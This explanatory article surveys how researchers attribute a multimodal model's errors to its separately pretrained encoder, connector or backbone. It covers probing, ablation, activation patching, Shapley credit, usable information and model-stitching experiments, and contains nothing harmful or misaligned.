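# Finding which part is responsible in AI systems built from separately pretrained modules

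## What are these systems, and what does it mean to say that one part caused an answer?

A multimodal language model takes in images or sound as well as text, and replies in text. Developers usually start with an encoder, a network already trained to turn pictures or recordings into vectors (lists of numbers). They combine it with a language model already trained on text alone, which serves as the backbone of the larger system. They then train a small connector to convert the encoder's vectors into a form the backbone accepts as input. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the blueprint that most such systems follow. Because the parts were trained differently, and often by different developers, it is natural to ask which one is at fault when the system gives a wrong answer.

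*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example in which a photograph shows a red traffic light, but the model answers that the light is green.

### From pixels to a word

LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient example because it is an open model that researchers have analyzed many times. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that the 13-billion-parameter version resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a 24-by-24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. The encoder is CLIP, a vision network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. It produces one vector of 1,024 numbers per patch. Inside CLIP, the patches exchange information through attention, which lets one position in a sequence draw on others, so the vector for the lamp also reflects the pole and the road. The connector then converts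 each of the 576 vectors into a vector of 5,120 numbers, the same length the backbone uses for pieces of text (*X-LLaVA* (2024) gives both vector lengths). These converted vectors are the visual tokens.

The backbone receives the 576 visual tokens followed by the few tokens of the question "What colour is the traffic light?" It passes them all through dozens of layers, then multiplies the vector at the last position by an output matrix to get a score for every entry in its vocabulary. It outputs "green" if that entry scores highest. The backbone holds more than 95 per cent of the parameters in the 7-billion version, according to *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024).

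These backbones process the row from left to right, and in most current systems the image comes before the question. As Veikherman and colleagues point out, the vectors at the visual positions therefore cannot depend on what the user asks. The lamp's vectors are the same whether the question is about the light or the weather, so the model can only pick out the lamp at the question's positions or later.

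Token counts vary widely. InternVL3.5-14B starts from a larger picture, 448 by 448 pixels, and merges each block of four patches into one token, which leaves 256 tokens. The Gemma 4 models cap the count at one of five settings between 70 and 1,120 (Gemma Team, 2026, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*). A lower count takes less compute but leaves fewer tokens to represent a small object such as a lamp.

### Connectors

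The simplest connector is a single matrix. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced LLaVA, computes the visual tokens as H = WZ, where Z holds the encoder's vectors and W is the trained matrix. At the sizes given above, W would have about 5 million entries, compared with 13 billion parameters in the backbone. Linear connectors are still used, for instance in *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026). LLaVA-1.5 and many later models instead use a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has two matrices with a nonlinear step between them. Both kinds of connector work patch by patch or block by block, so each visual token still corresponds to a place in the picture.

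A query-based resampler has a fixed set of learned query vectors, each of which gathers information from the entire image by attention. No token therefore belongs to the lamp by construction, and an investigator who wants to inspect "the lamp's token" first has to find out whether one exists. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) lists 32 tokens per image for MiniGPT-4, whose resampler is the Q-Former, and 256 for Qwen-VL-Chat. Cross-attention designs such as Flamingo leave the image out of the row of tokens and add attention layers that let the text positions draw on the image vectors directly.

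Information can also pass between modules by more than one route. In Qwen3-VL, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a two-layer network merges each block of four patch vectors into one visual token. Additional connectors take vectors from three depths of the encoder and add them to the first three layers of the backbone. An experimenter who intercepts only the ordinary visual tokens will miss the information these connectors carry.

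### What stays frozen in training

*ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) outlines the common training sequence. The encoder is first pretrained on its own. An alignment stage then updates only the connector, usually with the encoder and backbone frozen. Instruction tuning on questions and answers about images follows, usually with every part trainable, and many systems finish with reinforcement learning. Systems often depart from this sequence. Liu and colleagues aligned LLaVA on 595,000 image-caption pairs and then trained the connector and backbone together, but never trained the encoder. *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a stage that trains the encoder and connector while the backbone stays frozen. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes attaching vision first and sound last, training only a light connector for the sound.

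| System and stage | Encoder | Connector | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, alignment | frozen | trained | frozen |
| LLaVA, instruction tuning | frozen | trained | trained |
| SAIL-VL2, second stage | trained | trained | frozen |
| Qwen3-VL, alignment | frozen | trained | frozen |
| Qwen3-VL, later pretraining | trained | trained | trained |
| HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni, audio alignment | frozen | trained | frozen |

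These details determine what "the encoder" refers to. LLaVA uses OpenAI's released CLIP encoder unchanged, so a researcher can test CLIP alone and know that the result applies to the encoder inside the system. Qwen3-VL's encoder went through about two trillion tokens of joint training, so a defect in it may have arisen after the parts were combined.

The word "adapter" is ambiguous. Neo and colleagues use it for the connector, the module between encoder and backbone. Other papers use it for LoRA weights, which are added inside an existing network to modify it while training far fewer parameters than the network contains. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, LoRA at rank 16 trains two thin matrices with about 164,000 entries between them and adds their product to the original matrix of 26 million entries. Shapourian and colleagues use "adapter" for both in the same paper. In *Read Before You Use*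 (2026), for example, the LoRA weights are inside Qwen3-VL's backbone, while the encoder and connector stay frozen. The names "connector" and "LoRA weights" make the distinction clear.

Speech models are built the same way. According to Harwath and colleagues, the encoder is often a pretrained speech recogniser such as Whisper or Google's USM, and models such as SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio join it to a language model through a light connector. The smaller Gemma 4 models have a 305-million-parameter audio encoder that processes sound in 40-millisecond chunks. When the encoder began as a recogniser, the whole system may amount to a transcriber followed by a text model, a concern specific to speech.

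### How common the design still is

Models with published architectures are still usually assembled from separately pretrained modules. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, November 2026) says that most models use a pretrained vision encoder, and *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (July 2026) describes them in much the same way. By contrast, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a field shifting toward training on vision and language together from the beginning.

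Some of this disagreement is about words. The survey *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) classes Qwen3-VL as "native" although it has a separately pretrained encoder, and also calls encoder-based fusion the dominant approach to images. Whether a system contains an imported encoder is a separate question from how early its training mixes images with text. None of these authors gives a count, so "most" rests on their knowledge of the field.

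The clear exceptions are recent. Kimi K3 has an encoder, but its developers trained the encoder from scratch along with the backbone. Gemma 4 12B has no encoder. A single matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters maps patches of 48 by 48 pixels directly into the language model. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* gives speed and memory as the reasons. Thinking Machines Lab also released Inkling without an encoder, but Brown and colleagues note that its successor, Inkling 2 Small, has one with 292 million parameters.

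Gemma 4 12B has no separate encoder, but its early layers behave much like one. Harwath and colleagues gave the model the same speech recordings with different accompanying text and pictures, then compared the vectors at the sound positions. Through the first 12 of the 48 layers, the accompanying material hardly changed those vectors, and their similarity stayed well above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. An investigator can still ask at what depth a fault arises in such a model, but cannot remove the suspect part and test it as originally released, because it was never a separate module.

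### Three meanings of "the part responsible"

Someone who asks which part turned the red light into "green" may want to know where, between the pixels and the answer, the lamp's colour stopped being recoverable from the vectors (location). They may want to know which part would change the answer to "red" if an engineer altered it (influence). Or they may want to know which part's pretraining supplied the tendency to answer "green" (origin).

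The answers can differ. Suppose the lamp is so small that it fills a single patch. The encoder's vector for that patch carries the colour, but the connector loses the red when it merges that vector with three neighbouring ones that represent sky. An engineer could still fix the answer without changing the connector, by using an encoder that accepts larger pictures, so that the lamp covers several patches. The word "green" may have come from the backbone, as a guess that its training text made likely.

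Suppose instead that the colour survives the connector and remains readable deep inside the backbone. Veikherman and colleagues call this a utilization failure, because the evidence is present but does not decide the answer. They call it a representation failure when the evidence is absent. In this case the fault is located in the backbone, but a different encoder might still fix it by making the red signal strong enough to decide the answer.

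In real systems too, disabling the part that normally does most of a task can change the outcome far less than one would expect. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, studied how LLaVA-type models represent parts of objects, such as a cat's ear. Normally most of that information forms in CLIP, the image encoder, where the patches of the ear draw on the rest of the cat. When the researchers cut those links, the language model backbone rebuilt much of the missing information.

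Brown and colleagues trained families of systems on common data and found that the encoder improved performance even without separate pretraining. With a backbone of 1.7 billion parameters, leaving out the encoder lowered the average score on visual questions from 44.4 to 39.0 per cent. Training the encoder from random weights instead of pretraining it separately did not lower the score when total compute was equal.

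A behavior can also originate in the backbone. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared systems' answers to real images with a blind baseline, their answers to a blank image. On several visual tasks, the spread of choices was strikingly similar. The encoder and backbone had stayed frozen, so only the connector had been trained since assembly, and the likely source of this pattern is the language model's own training. "The encoder's fault" can thus mean any of three things, and because the parts also interact, no simple split into percentages will settle which is meant.

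### Four basic instruments

A probe is a small model, often just a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to read one fact, such as the lamp's colour, from another model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds on new images, the vectors probably contain the fact in accessible form. Veikherman and colleagues caution that a probe may succeed by using a correlated cue, and that it may also miss evidence that is there.

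The logit lens requires no training. It applies the backbone's output matrix to a vector from an intermediate layer and lists the words that score highest. For a visual token from the lamp, the top word might be "red". Strictly, these are plausible next words, so they may not describe what the vector represents. In an example from *LatentLens* (2026), the logit lens gives "potato" for an image patch, while the paper's own method gives "couch".

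Ablation means removing or neutralising a component to see how the output changes. Neo and colleagues replaced the visual tokens covering an object with an average token computed from 50,000 other images, then checked whether the model could still name the object. They used an average token instead of zeros to keep the input close to what the backbone normally receives.

Activation patching copies internal vectors from one run of a model into another. For example, a model can be asked the colour of a lamp in two photographs that are identical except that the lamp is red in one and green in the other. At a chosen layer, the lamp's vectors from the red run then replace those in the green run. If the answer changes to "red", the lamp's vectors at that layer are enough to determine the colour in the answer.

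Probes and the logit lens give evidence about location, while ablation and patching give evidence about influence. None of the four can establish origin, because each examines a single finished system. To establish origin, a researcher needs a matched comparison between two systems that share every part except the one under test, and someone must have trained both.

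## Why can blame not simply be divided among the parts?

The obvious way to apportion blame is to repair one part at a time and see how much the whole system improves. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) did this for a system that captions photographs. The system predates multimodal language models, but its parts pass words to one another, so people can correct each part's output.

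The captioning system had three components. A visual detector with a 1,000-word vocabulary listed words that seemed to fit the image, with a confidence score for each. A language model, far simpler than today's, turned the list into 500 candidate captions without access to the image. A reranker then compared the captions with the image and chose one.

### Repairs made by hand

No perfect detector existed, so the researchers paid crowdworkers to simulate one. For 1,000 images, workers compared the photograph with the detector's list and added or removed objects and activities. They also removed language model captions that were clumsy or described implausible scenes, and chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers put each corrected output back into the system, ran the later components on it, and had workers rate the final captions.

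| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | 50% |

The designers had expected the detector to be the part most worth improving, but the experiment pointed to the reranker. The gains from repairing each of the three parts separately add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 from repairing everything, so on these averages blame seems to divide rather well.

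Blame is hard to divide because the gain from improving one part depends on the others. The reranker's gain depends on the captions it receives. For 19.2 per cent of the images, most workers found no good caption among the ten, so even perfect reranking could not help. The detector's gain depends on the components that use its output. Correcting only the objects in its list raised satisfaction to 69.1 per cent, while correcting only the activities left it at 57.1 per cent, slightly below the unrepaired system. A difference that small could be chance, but individual captions show how correcting an activity can make the result worse. The language model sometimes could not build a sensible sentence around the correct activity, and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office".

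Nushi and colleagues describe two obstacles to assigning blame. The first is entanglement, where the quality of one component's work depends on another's, so their errors cannot be separated. In one case, an image-captioning system mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57, the language model wrote an odd sentence around the word, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the score. Better work by any of the three might have prevented the mistake.

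The other obstacle is non-monotonic error, where improving a component makes the final output worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed "computer". When workers corrected the list, the caption got worse because the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and wrote about a person instead.

In follow-up work on the same captioner, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), in *Towards Accountable AI*, note that several small errors often cause a failure together. Lourenço, Freire and Shasha (2020), in *Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines*, allow for this by defining a root cause as a combination of settings under which every run fails. The cause is minimal if no smaller combination has the same property. Their method tests a suspected combination by varying everything else. In their example, gradient boosting, a learning algorithm, seemed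 to be the cause until it succeeded under an older version of the software library. Other algorithms then failed under the new version, which turned out to be the cause. A minimal cause can be a single setting, as it was here, but it can also be a combination of several.

### When a better part makes a worse system

Non-monotonic error can persist even when the later components are retrained to suit the improved one. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports an example from a driving system in which one model estimates depth from a pair of camera images, and separate detectors use the estimates to find cars and pedestrians. Training the depth model on a different objective cut its test error from 1.28 to 1.21. The researchers then retrained the detectors on the new estimates. Average precision for cars, a standard detection score, still fell from 39.91 to 38.75 with one detector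 design and from 33.64 to 32.78 with another. The new depth model was better at short range but worse at long range, and most cars were far away.

With the new depth model, one detector's pedestrian score dropped from 34.42 to 27.64, even though the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new model was better. The researchers suspected that noisy examples of distant pedestrians were harming the detector's training. When they removed those examples, the new depth model raised the score from 30.53 to 34.20. So whether changing the depth model counts as a repair depends on the detector's training data.

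Wu and colleagues split the error of a two-model system into three terms:

- Upstream error is what would remain even if the best possible second model read the first model's output.
- Approximation error is the extra error that arises because the second model's form is too limited to match that ideal reader.
- Estimation error is the further extra that comes from training on limited data with an imperfect procedure.

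The terms add up exactly, but they don't separate the faults of two modules. A new encoder with richer vectors could lower the first term and raise the second, if the connector is a single matrix and the new detail can only be read nonlinearly. It could also raise the third, if there are too few image-text pairs to learn from. In both cases, changing the encoder increases the later parts' error even though nobody has made those parts worse.

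### Vectors that nobody can correct

The crowdworker method requires that people can read what passes between the components, as Nushi and colleagues state. In LLaVA-1.5, the visual tokens for one image contain nearly three million numbers. A worker who sees that the lamp is red cannot write down the vectors that a faultless encoder would have produced. There is also no single correct set of vectors, because a set is correct if this particular backbone can use it.

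An engineer can install another encoder or copy in vectors from another image. With either intervention, the engineer compares one imperfect part with another, whereas the crowdworkers compared the part with something close to its ideal.

In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) test components for consistency, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. For example, adding artificial fog to a photograph should not change an object detector's main findings. They give each component rules of this kind and count a run as a failure if any component breaks one. A component's failure-contribution score is the fraction of failed runs in which it broke a rule. They warn against simply blaming the first component to break a rule, since an earlier one may have passed on an error that its own rules did not cover.

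The scores need not add up to 100 per cent, because they measure association and several components may break rules in the same run. For an encoder, somebody must also decide how far its vectors may move before the change counts as a fault, and the right tolerance depends on the backbone that takes them as input.

### Splitting a gain between two repairs

Interactions between parts make blame hard to divide even when every part can be repaired and every measurement is exact. A hypothetical model answers 40 per cent of questions about documents correctly. Its encoder blurs small print, and its backbone makes little use of small print even when it is legible. Repairing either part alone raises accuracy to 45 per cent, but repairing both raises it to 80 per cent.

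Repairing the encoder first credits it with 5 points and the backbone with the remaining 35. Repairing the backbone first reverses these credits. Nothing about the system makes either order more correct.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages over all the orders. For a system of n parts, the credit of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of parts that leaves out part i, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the accuracy when exactly the parts in S have been repaired. With two parts each weight is one half, so the encoder receives ½ × (45 − 40) + ½ × (80 − 45) = 20 points. The backbone also receives 20, and the two credits add up to the full gain of 40.

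This rule has a strong claim to fairness. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) explains that it is the only rule that distributes the whole gain, gives nothing to a part that never affects it, gives interchangeable parts equal credit, and is linear in the quantity being shared. But it can assign the same credits to the parts of three very different systems.

| Invented system | No repair | Encoder only | Backbone only | Both | Credit of each part |
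|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both repairs needed | 40 | 45 | 45 | 80 | 20 |
| Repairs independent | 40 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Either repair nearly enough | 40 | 75 | 75 | 80 | 20 |

A team that could repair only one part would gain 5, 20 or 35 points, depending on which system it had. The credits don't show this difference because they are 20 in all three cases. They leave out the interaction, v(both) − v(encoder) − v(backbone) + v(none), which is 30, 0 and −30 respectively. A linear component attribution, which fits one additive weight per part, would also assign 20 throughout. Computing the Shapley value exactly requires the accuracies in the table, and it would be better to publish those.

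### Credit in systems of agents

Most recent work on this problem concerns agents built from several language-model modules. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. They started with a small model, Llama 3 8B, in all four and tested every one of the 16 combinations of upgrades to a stronger model. On algebra problems, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the stronger model, the effect of upgrading one module depended heavily on which others were upgraded. The agent solved 21.6 per cent of the problems with no upgrades and 18.4 per cent with only the planner upgraded, a drop that the paper's text describes as an improvement. It solved 63.2 per cent with both the planner and the action module upgraded, and 78.0 per cent when the reasoning module was upgraded as well.

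Yang and colleagues also repeated a robot-cooperation test with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the starting model, and the Shapley values changed. Among pairs of tested models, 92 per cent kept their order on reasoning, but only 58 per cent did on reflection. Random reordering would preserve about 50 per cent. A part's credit therefore depends on what is used as its unimproved version.

*Rethinking Data Value* points out that the classical Shapley value may rate contributions in contexts that never occur in the real pipeline. Pairing a new encoder with the old connector in a multimodal model, for example, creates such a context. The connector was trained to convert a different encoder's vectors, so a low score for this pair may reflect only the mismatch. Training a new connector removes the mismatch but changes a second part.

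Dividing blame is easier when each part has a known correct output. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) applies the Shapley value to loan-loss forecasts that combine separate models of default, loss after default and early repayment. Once the loans have ended, the actual value of each quantity is on record, so an analyst can substitute it for any model's estimate.

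Agents seldom have such records, so their developers use substitutes. *AEL* (2026) defines Shapley credit over all eight combinations of a planner, tools and memory, but its main configuration gives each module a third of the credit. In *CANTANTE* (2026), a language model compares several runs of the same query under different settings and gives each agent a credit between −1 and +1. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) computes Shapley-style credit from a single run by tracing which agent produced or passed on each piece of content in the final answer. This avoids reruns but requires agents to exchange text that can be traced.

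Assigning blame is hard even when the parts communicate in readable text. According to *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026), methods that attribute failures in multi-agent systems find the decisive step in only about a third of failed runs, even with a complete record of execution. *CARE* (2026), which covers customer-service agents in production, describes replaying a failed case, where feasible, while varying the model, the instructions and the tools independently. If that does not isolate the cause, the case stays labelled "multi-cause" or "unknown". An auditor of a multimodal model needs the same two labels, probably more often.

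### Where one module ends is partly a convention

Write E for the encoder and C for the connector. Take any invertible map A, such as a rotation of the encoder's 1,024-dimensional space. Replace E by A∘E, which applies the encoder and then the map, and replace C by C∘A⁻¹, which undoes the map before applying the connector. For every image x,

(C∘A⁻¹)((A∘E)(x)) = C(E(x)).

If the connector is a matrix W, multiplying the encoder's output by an invertible matrix A can be offset by replacing W with WA⁻¹, which has the same number of entries. The backbone then receives exactly the same visual tokens and gives the same answers, so no test of the whole system's answers can reveal which version is installed.

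The two versions behave identically when nobody interferes with them, but tests inside the system can give different results. Imagine that an encoder describes a lamp by two numbers, redness and brightness, and that a bright green lamp yields (0.1, 0.8). If an investigator ablates brightness by setting the second number to zero, the connector still receives the correct redness, 0.1. Now let A replace the first number with the sum of the two, so that the encoder outputs (0.9, 0.8) and the connector subtracts the second number from the first to recover the redness. Setting the second number to zero now gives a recovered redness of 0.9, which makes the green lamp look red.

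Some findings still hold after the change. If the colour is absent from E(x), it is also absent from A(E(x)), because an invertible map neither adds nor removes information. When A is linear, a linear probe with adjusted weights can recover the same facts as before. But claims about single coordinates, or about how similar two encoder vectors are, generally depend on which version is used. The results of swapping experiments do too, because the original encoder no longer works with the altered connector, although neither part has become worse at its task.

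LLaVA uses CLIP unchanged, which is a good reason to draw the boundary between modules where CLIP ends. This reason is strongest for questions of origin and weaker for questions about which module performs a given computation, particularly once developers have trained the encoder and connector together.

### Information can only be lost, but it can become easier to use

One asymmetry between the parts does not depend on any convention. Let Y be the lamp's true colour, X the image, Z the encoder's vectors and T the visual tokens. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If each stage works only from the output of the stage before, the data-processing inequality says that

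I(Y; T) ≤ I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X).

Later stages cannot recover information that an earlier stage has lost. If a photograph with a red light and one with a green light produce identical encoder vectors, no connector or backbone can tell them apart. The backbone may still answer "red" correctly by luck, or because red is the more common answer in its training data.

An investigator has to apply the inequality to everything that passes between the stages. Colour missing from Qwen3-VL's ordinary visual tokens may still arrive through its extra connectors, and the wording of a question can also reveal it. Even a single route may carry the colour indirectly. On a standard vertical traffic light, the red lamp is at the top, so vectors that record only which lamp is lit still determine its colour.

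The inequality also doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense, it carries the same information about its subject as the plain text, because anyone with unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it is useless to a reader with realistic computing power.

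Their measure makes the reader explicit. Let V be a family of permitted predictors, for instance all logistic regressions. Define H_V(Y | X) as the lowest average prediction error, measured as −log of the probability given to the true answer, that any member of V can achieve when it sees X. Define H_V(Y | ∅) in the same way for predictors that see nothing. The usable information is the difference:

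I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

An invented example shows how usable information can grow. An encoder outputs two random bits, and a lamp is red exactly when the bits differ. Together the bits determine the colour, so their mutual information with it is one bit. But a logistic regression on the two bits does no better than guessing, so the information usable by that family of predictors is zero. If a later layer computes whether the bits differ and passes on the result, the same kind of regression predicts the colour perfectly, and the usable information rises to one bit.

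Xu and colleagues describe this as creating usable information through computation. *Data Checklist* (2024) cautions that the new feature adds no information and only makes existing information easier to use, so the data-processing inequality still holds for mutual information.

Blame is hard to assign when the encoder's output contains the colour in a form this backbone cannot decode. An engineer could change the encoder to represent the colour more simply, or change the connector or backbone to decode it, so the fault lies in how the parts fit together. A probe cannot establish by itself that this has happened, because it may be able to decode more or less than the backbone can.

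### A backbone that makes up for a weakened encoder

Takishita and colleagues show both effects in real models with experiments on animal parts. They used 567 images of people and six kinds of animal, with 2,840 labelled parts such as a cat's ear or a horse's hoof. They applied the logit lens to the visual tokens at each layer of the backbone to see how high the correct word ranked. The score for each part is 1 − log(rank)/log(vocabulary size), taken from the best patch in its region. With a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, a score of 0.9 means the correct word ranks about third, and 0.5 means it ranks about 180th.

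In the intact LLaVA-1.5 13B, Takishita and colleagues found average scores for parts between 0.82, for people, and 0.92, for cows. They then blocked attention between the patches of the part and the rest of the image, in the encoder, in the backbone or in both. The paper presents these results as curves, and their order is clear:

- Blocking attention in the backbone alone lowered the scores only slightly.
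- Blocking it in the encoder alone lowered them somewhat more, but they stayed much closer to the intact model's scores than to those with both blocked.
- Blocking it in both produced a large drop.

This matches the invented system in which either repair was nearly enough. An investigator who disabled one module at a time would find that neither mattered much for recognizing parts, and would miss that the model needs at least one of them.

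The recovery does not contradict the data-processing inequality. When the ear's patches cannot use information from the rest of the cat inside the encoder, that information still reaches the backbone through the other patches' visual tokens, and the backbone combines it with the ear's. As the researchers blocked more encoder layers, the rise in scores moved to later layers of the backbone, which fits this explanation.

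Recovery also has limits. With attention blocked in the last six of the encoder's 24 layers, the 13-billion-parameter model scored almost as well as when intact, but BakLLaVA, which has a 7-billion-parameter backbone, still scored considerably lower than when intact. Blocking the last 18 layers lowered scores about as much as blocking all 24. Takishita and colleagues infer that the first six layers do visual work that the backbone cannot replace. However, the middle layers seem to do that work instead, since leaving attention intact in only the first six made almost no difference.

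In a further test of usable information, the researchers used CLIP's own text encoder to identify the same parts from CLIP's image representation. It scored far below LLaVA, even after they restricted that representation to the relevant region. Someone who tested CLIP only with its own text encoder would have concluded that CLIP does not represent animal parts well, yet LLaVA's backbone can identify them using the same image encoder.

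Takishita and colleagues tested only models that pass every image patch to the backbone. They say their method does not extend to systems that pool or sample patches first, such as BLIP-2 and Qwen2-VL. They also measured which words can be read from the visual tokens, which is different from measuring whether a model answers a user's questions correctly.

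## What does it show when parts of two models can be joined and still work?

Replacing a suspect encoder is the most direct way to test it, but the replacement needs a newly trained connector. Researchers have studied such joints in image classifiers for over a decade, under the name model stitching. Their results limit what anyone can conclude from a replacement, whether it works or fails.

A stitching experiment starts with two trained networks, a source A and a target B. The experimenter keeps the early layers of A and the later layers of B, freezes both, and trains only a stitch layer S between them. For an image x, the stitched network computes

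F(x) = H(T_B(S(R_A(x)))).

Here R_A(x) is the vectors that A's early layers produce, T_B is B's later layers, and H is the last step, which turns B's final features into an answer. To compare F with B, *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) defines the stitching penalty as the error of F, with the best stitch layer available, minus the error of B. If the penalty is zero or negative, B's later layers work at least as well with A's vectors, passed through the stitch layer, as with B's own.

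The stitch layer has to be weak, because a powerful one could solve the task with almost any input. Most experimenters use an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) and apply the same map at every position in the image. LLaVA's linear connector has nearly the same form.

### The early results

The method goes back to *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014), which called the hybrids "Franken-CNNs". The target was AlexNet, an image classifier with a 43 per cent error on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One source was also trained on ImageNet, and another on Places, a collection of scenes. When the networks were joined after the first layer, the error stayed at 43 per cent with either source. After the fifth layer, it rose to 50 per cent with the ImageNet source and 65 per cent with the Places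 source. Without a stitch layer, it exceeded 99 per cent. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers compute generic image features and later ones are more specific to a task.

Bansal and colleagues found evidence that all successful networks develop similar internals (the "Anna Karenina" scenario), rather than each developing its own incompatible ones (the "snowflakes" scenario). When networks that had learned ImageNet without labels supplied the early layers of a network trained with labels, accuracy fell by at most about 5 percentage points. Early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. As a control, they took layers from an untrained network with random weights. Accuracy then fell sharply, especially when the networks were joined at later layers, which showed that the stitch layer was not solving the task by itself.

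Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) independently reported in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* that a single affine layer could join networks of the same design trained from different starting weights, often with little loss of accuracy. They also showed that the result depends on how this stitch layer is trained.

### Three ways to train the joint

- Layer matching trains S to reproduce the vectors that B's later layers normally receive. It minimises the average over images of ‖S(R_A(x)) − R_B(x)‖².
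- Final-feature matching makes the comparison at the end of the target. It minimises the average of ‖T_B(S(R_A(x))) − T_B(R_B(x))‖².
- Task-loss training ignores B's own vectors and minimises the average of ℓ(F(x), y), where y is the correct label and ℓ is a penalty for wrong answers, usually cross-entropy.

Layer matching and final-feature matching don't need labels, but they need B's early layers to produce the vectors being imitated. Task-loss training needs labels but not B's early layers.

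When S is a matrix, layer matching is an ordinary least-squares problem. Let each row of P hold a vector from A and the same row of Q hold B's vector for the same image and position. The best matrix is P⁺Q, where P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P. Csiszárik and colleagues found that with this solution, accuracy stayed fairly high at many layers but collapsed at several others, while task-loss training on the same networks came close to B's accuracy. This is to be expected, because layer matching counts every discrepancy equally, including those in directions that B's later layers ignore. Task-loss training therefore looked like the fairer test of whether B could use A's vectors, and many later experimenters adopted it.

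### Joints that work between the wrong layers

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small residual networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and stitched all 256 ordered pairs at every combination of blocks. Vectors from a late layer of the source worked at almost any earlier point in the target, although the researchers had expected good accuracy only between layers at similar depths. An image could pass through most of one network, enter another near its beginning, and still be classified correctly.

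The researchers offered two explanations. The source's late vectors may still carry the class, so that the stitch layer only has to deliver it. The other explanation, which they called the hacking hypothesis, is that the stitch layer produces unrealistic vectors that happen to trigger the right answer. They measured how far the stitched vectors lay from the ones the target normally receives. The distances gave some support to the hacking hypothesis, but not enough to confirm it.

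Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found much stronger evidence. They used a sanity check that any measure of similarity ought to pass. Within one network, each layer should be most similar to itself, because a stitch layer that changes nothing joins a layer to itself perfectly. When they trained the stitch layers on the task loss and used accuracy as the measure, only 63.75 per cent of layers in their residual networks and 24.17 per cent in their small vision transformers came out as most similar to themselves, whereas all layers did with layer matching.

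Balogh and Jelasity then trained a detector for each layer to distinguish the vectors that the layer normally produces from those it produces for unrelated images. Task-loss training mostly yielded vectors that the detectors classed as foreign, often separating them completely from normal ones, while accuracy stayed excellent. This happened even in some cases where a layer was joined to itself, where the stitch layer started as the identity map and training moved it away. But where layer matching gave high accuracy, the vectors were normal.

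These were small classifiers on an easy dataset, and Balogh and Jelasity say they do not know how general the problem is. But much of the earlier case for similarity relied on networks of this kind.

### Colours, noise and birdsong

A stitched network can also work when the source contains nothing that the target's later layers were trained to recognise. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, using handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with coloured backgrounds added. They trained one network on images in which only the digit's shape predicted the label, and another on images in which only the background colour did. They then trained a stitch layer on images in which both shape and colour predicted the label. With the colour network as the source and the shape network as the target, the stitched network's accuracy exceeded the target's own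 at every layer they tried.

Smith and colleagues then removed the shapes, because a defender of stitching could argue that shape information may have leaked through the colour network even though that network had no use for it. The new source network received only plain patches of colour, and the target had learned from greyscale digits, on which it scored 99.0 per cent. They trained and tested the stitch layer on colour patches alone. Accuracy was 100 per cent at every layer, even though the later layers of the digit classifier were now using digit labels for colours (for example, "3" might stand for green).

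The two percentages measure different tasks, and plain colours are easier to tell apart than handwriting, so the extra point means little. As Smith and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment also departs from the usual procedure, in which the stitch layer learns the target's own task. It does show that a stitched network can reach high accuracy when the source has no information about digits. The earlier experiment followed the usual procedure but left room for leakage, so the two together leave a defender few objections to raise.

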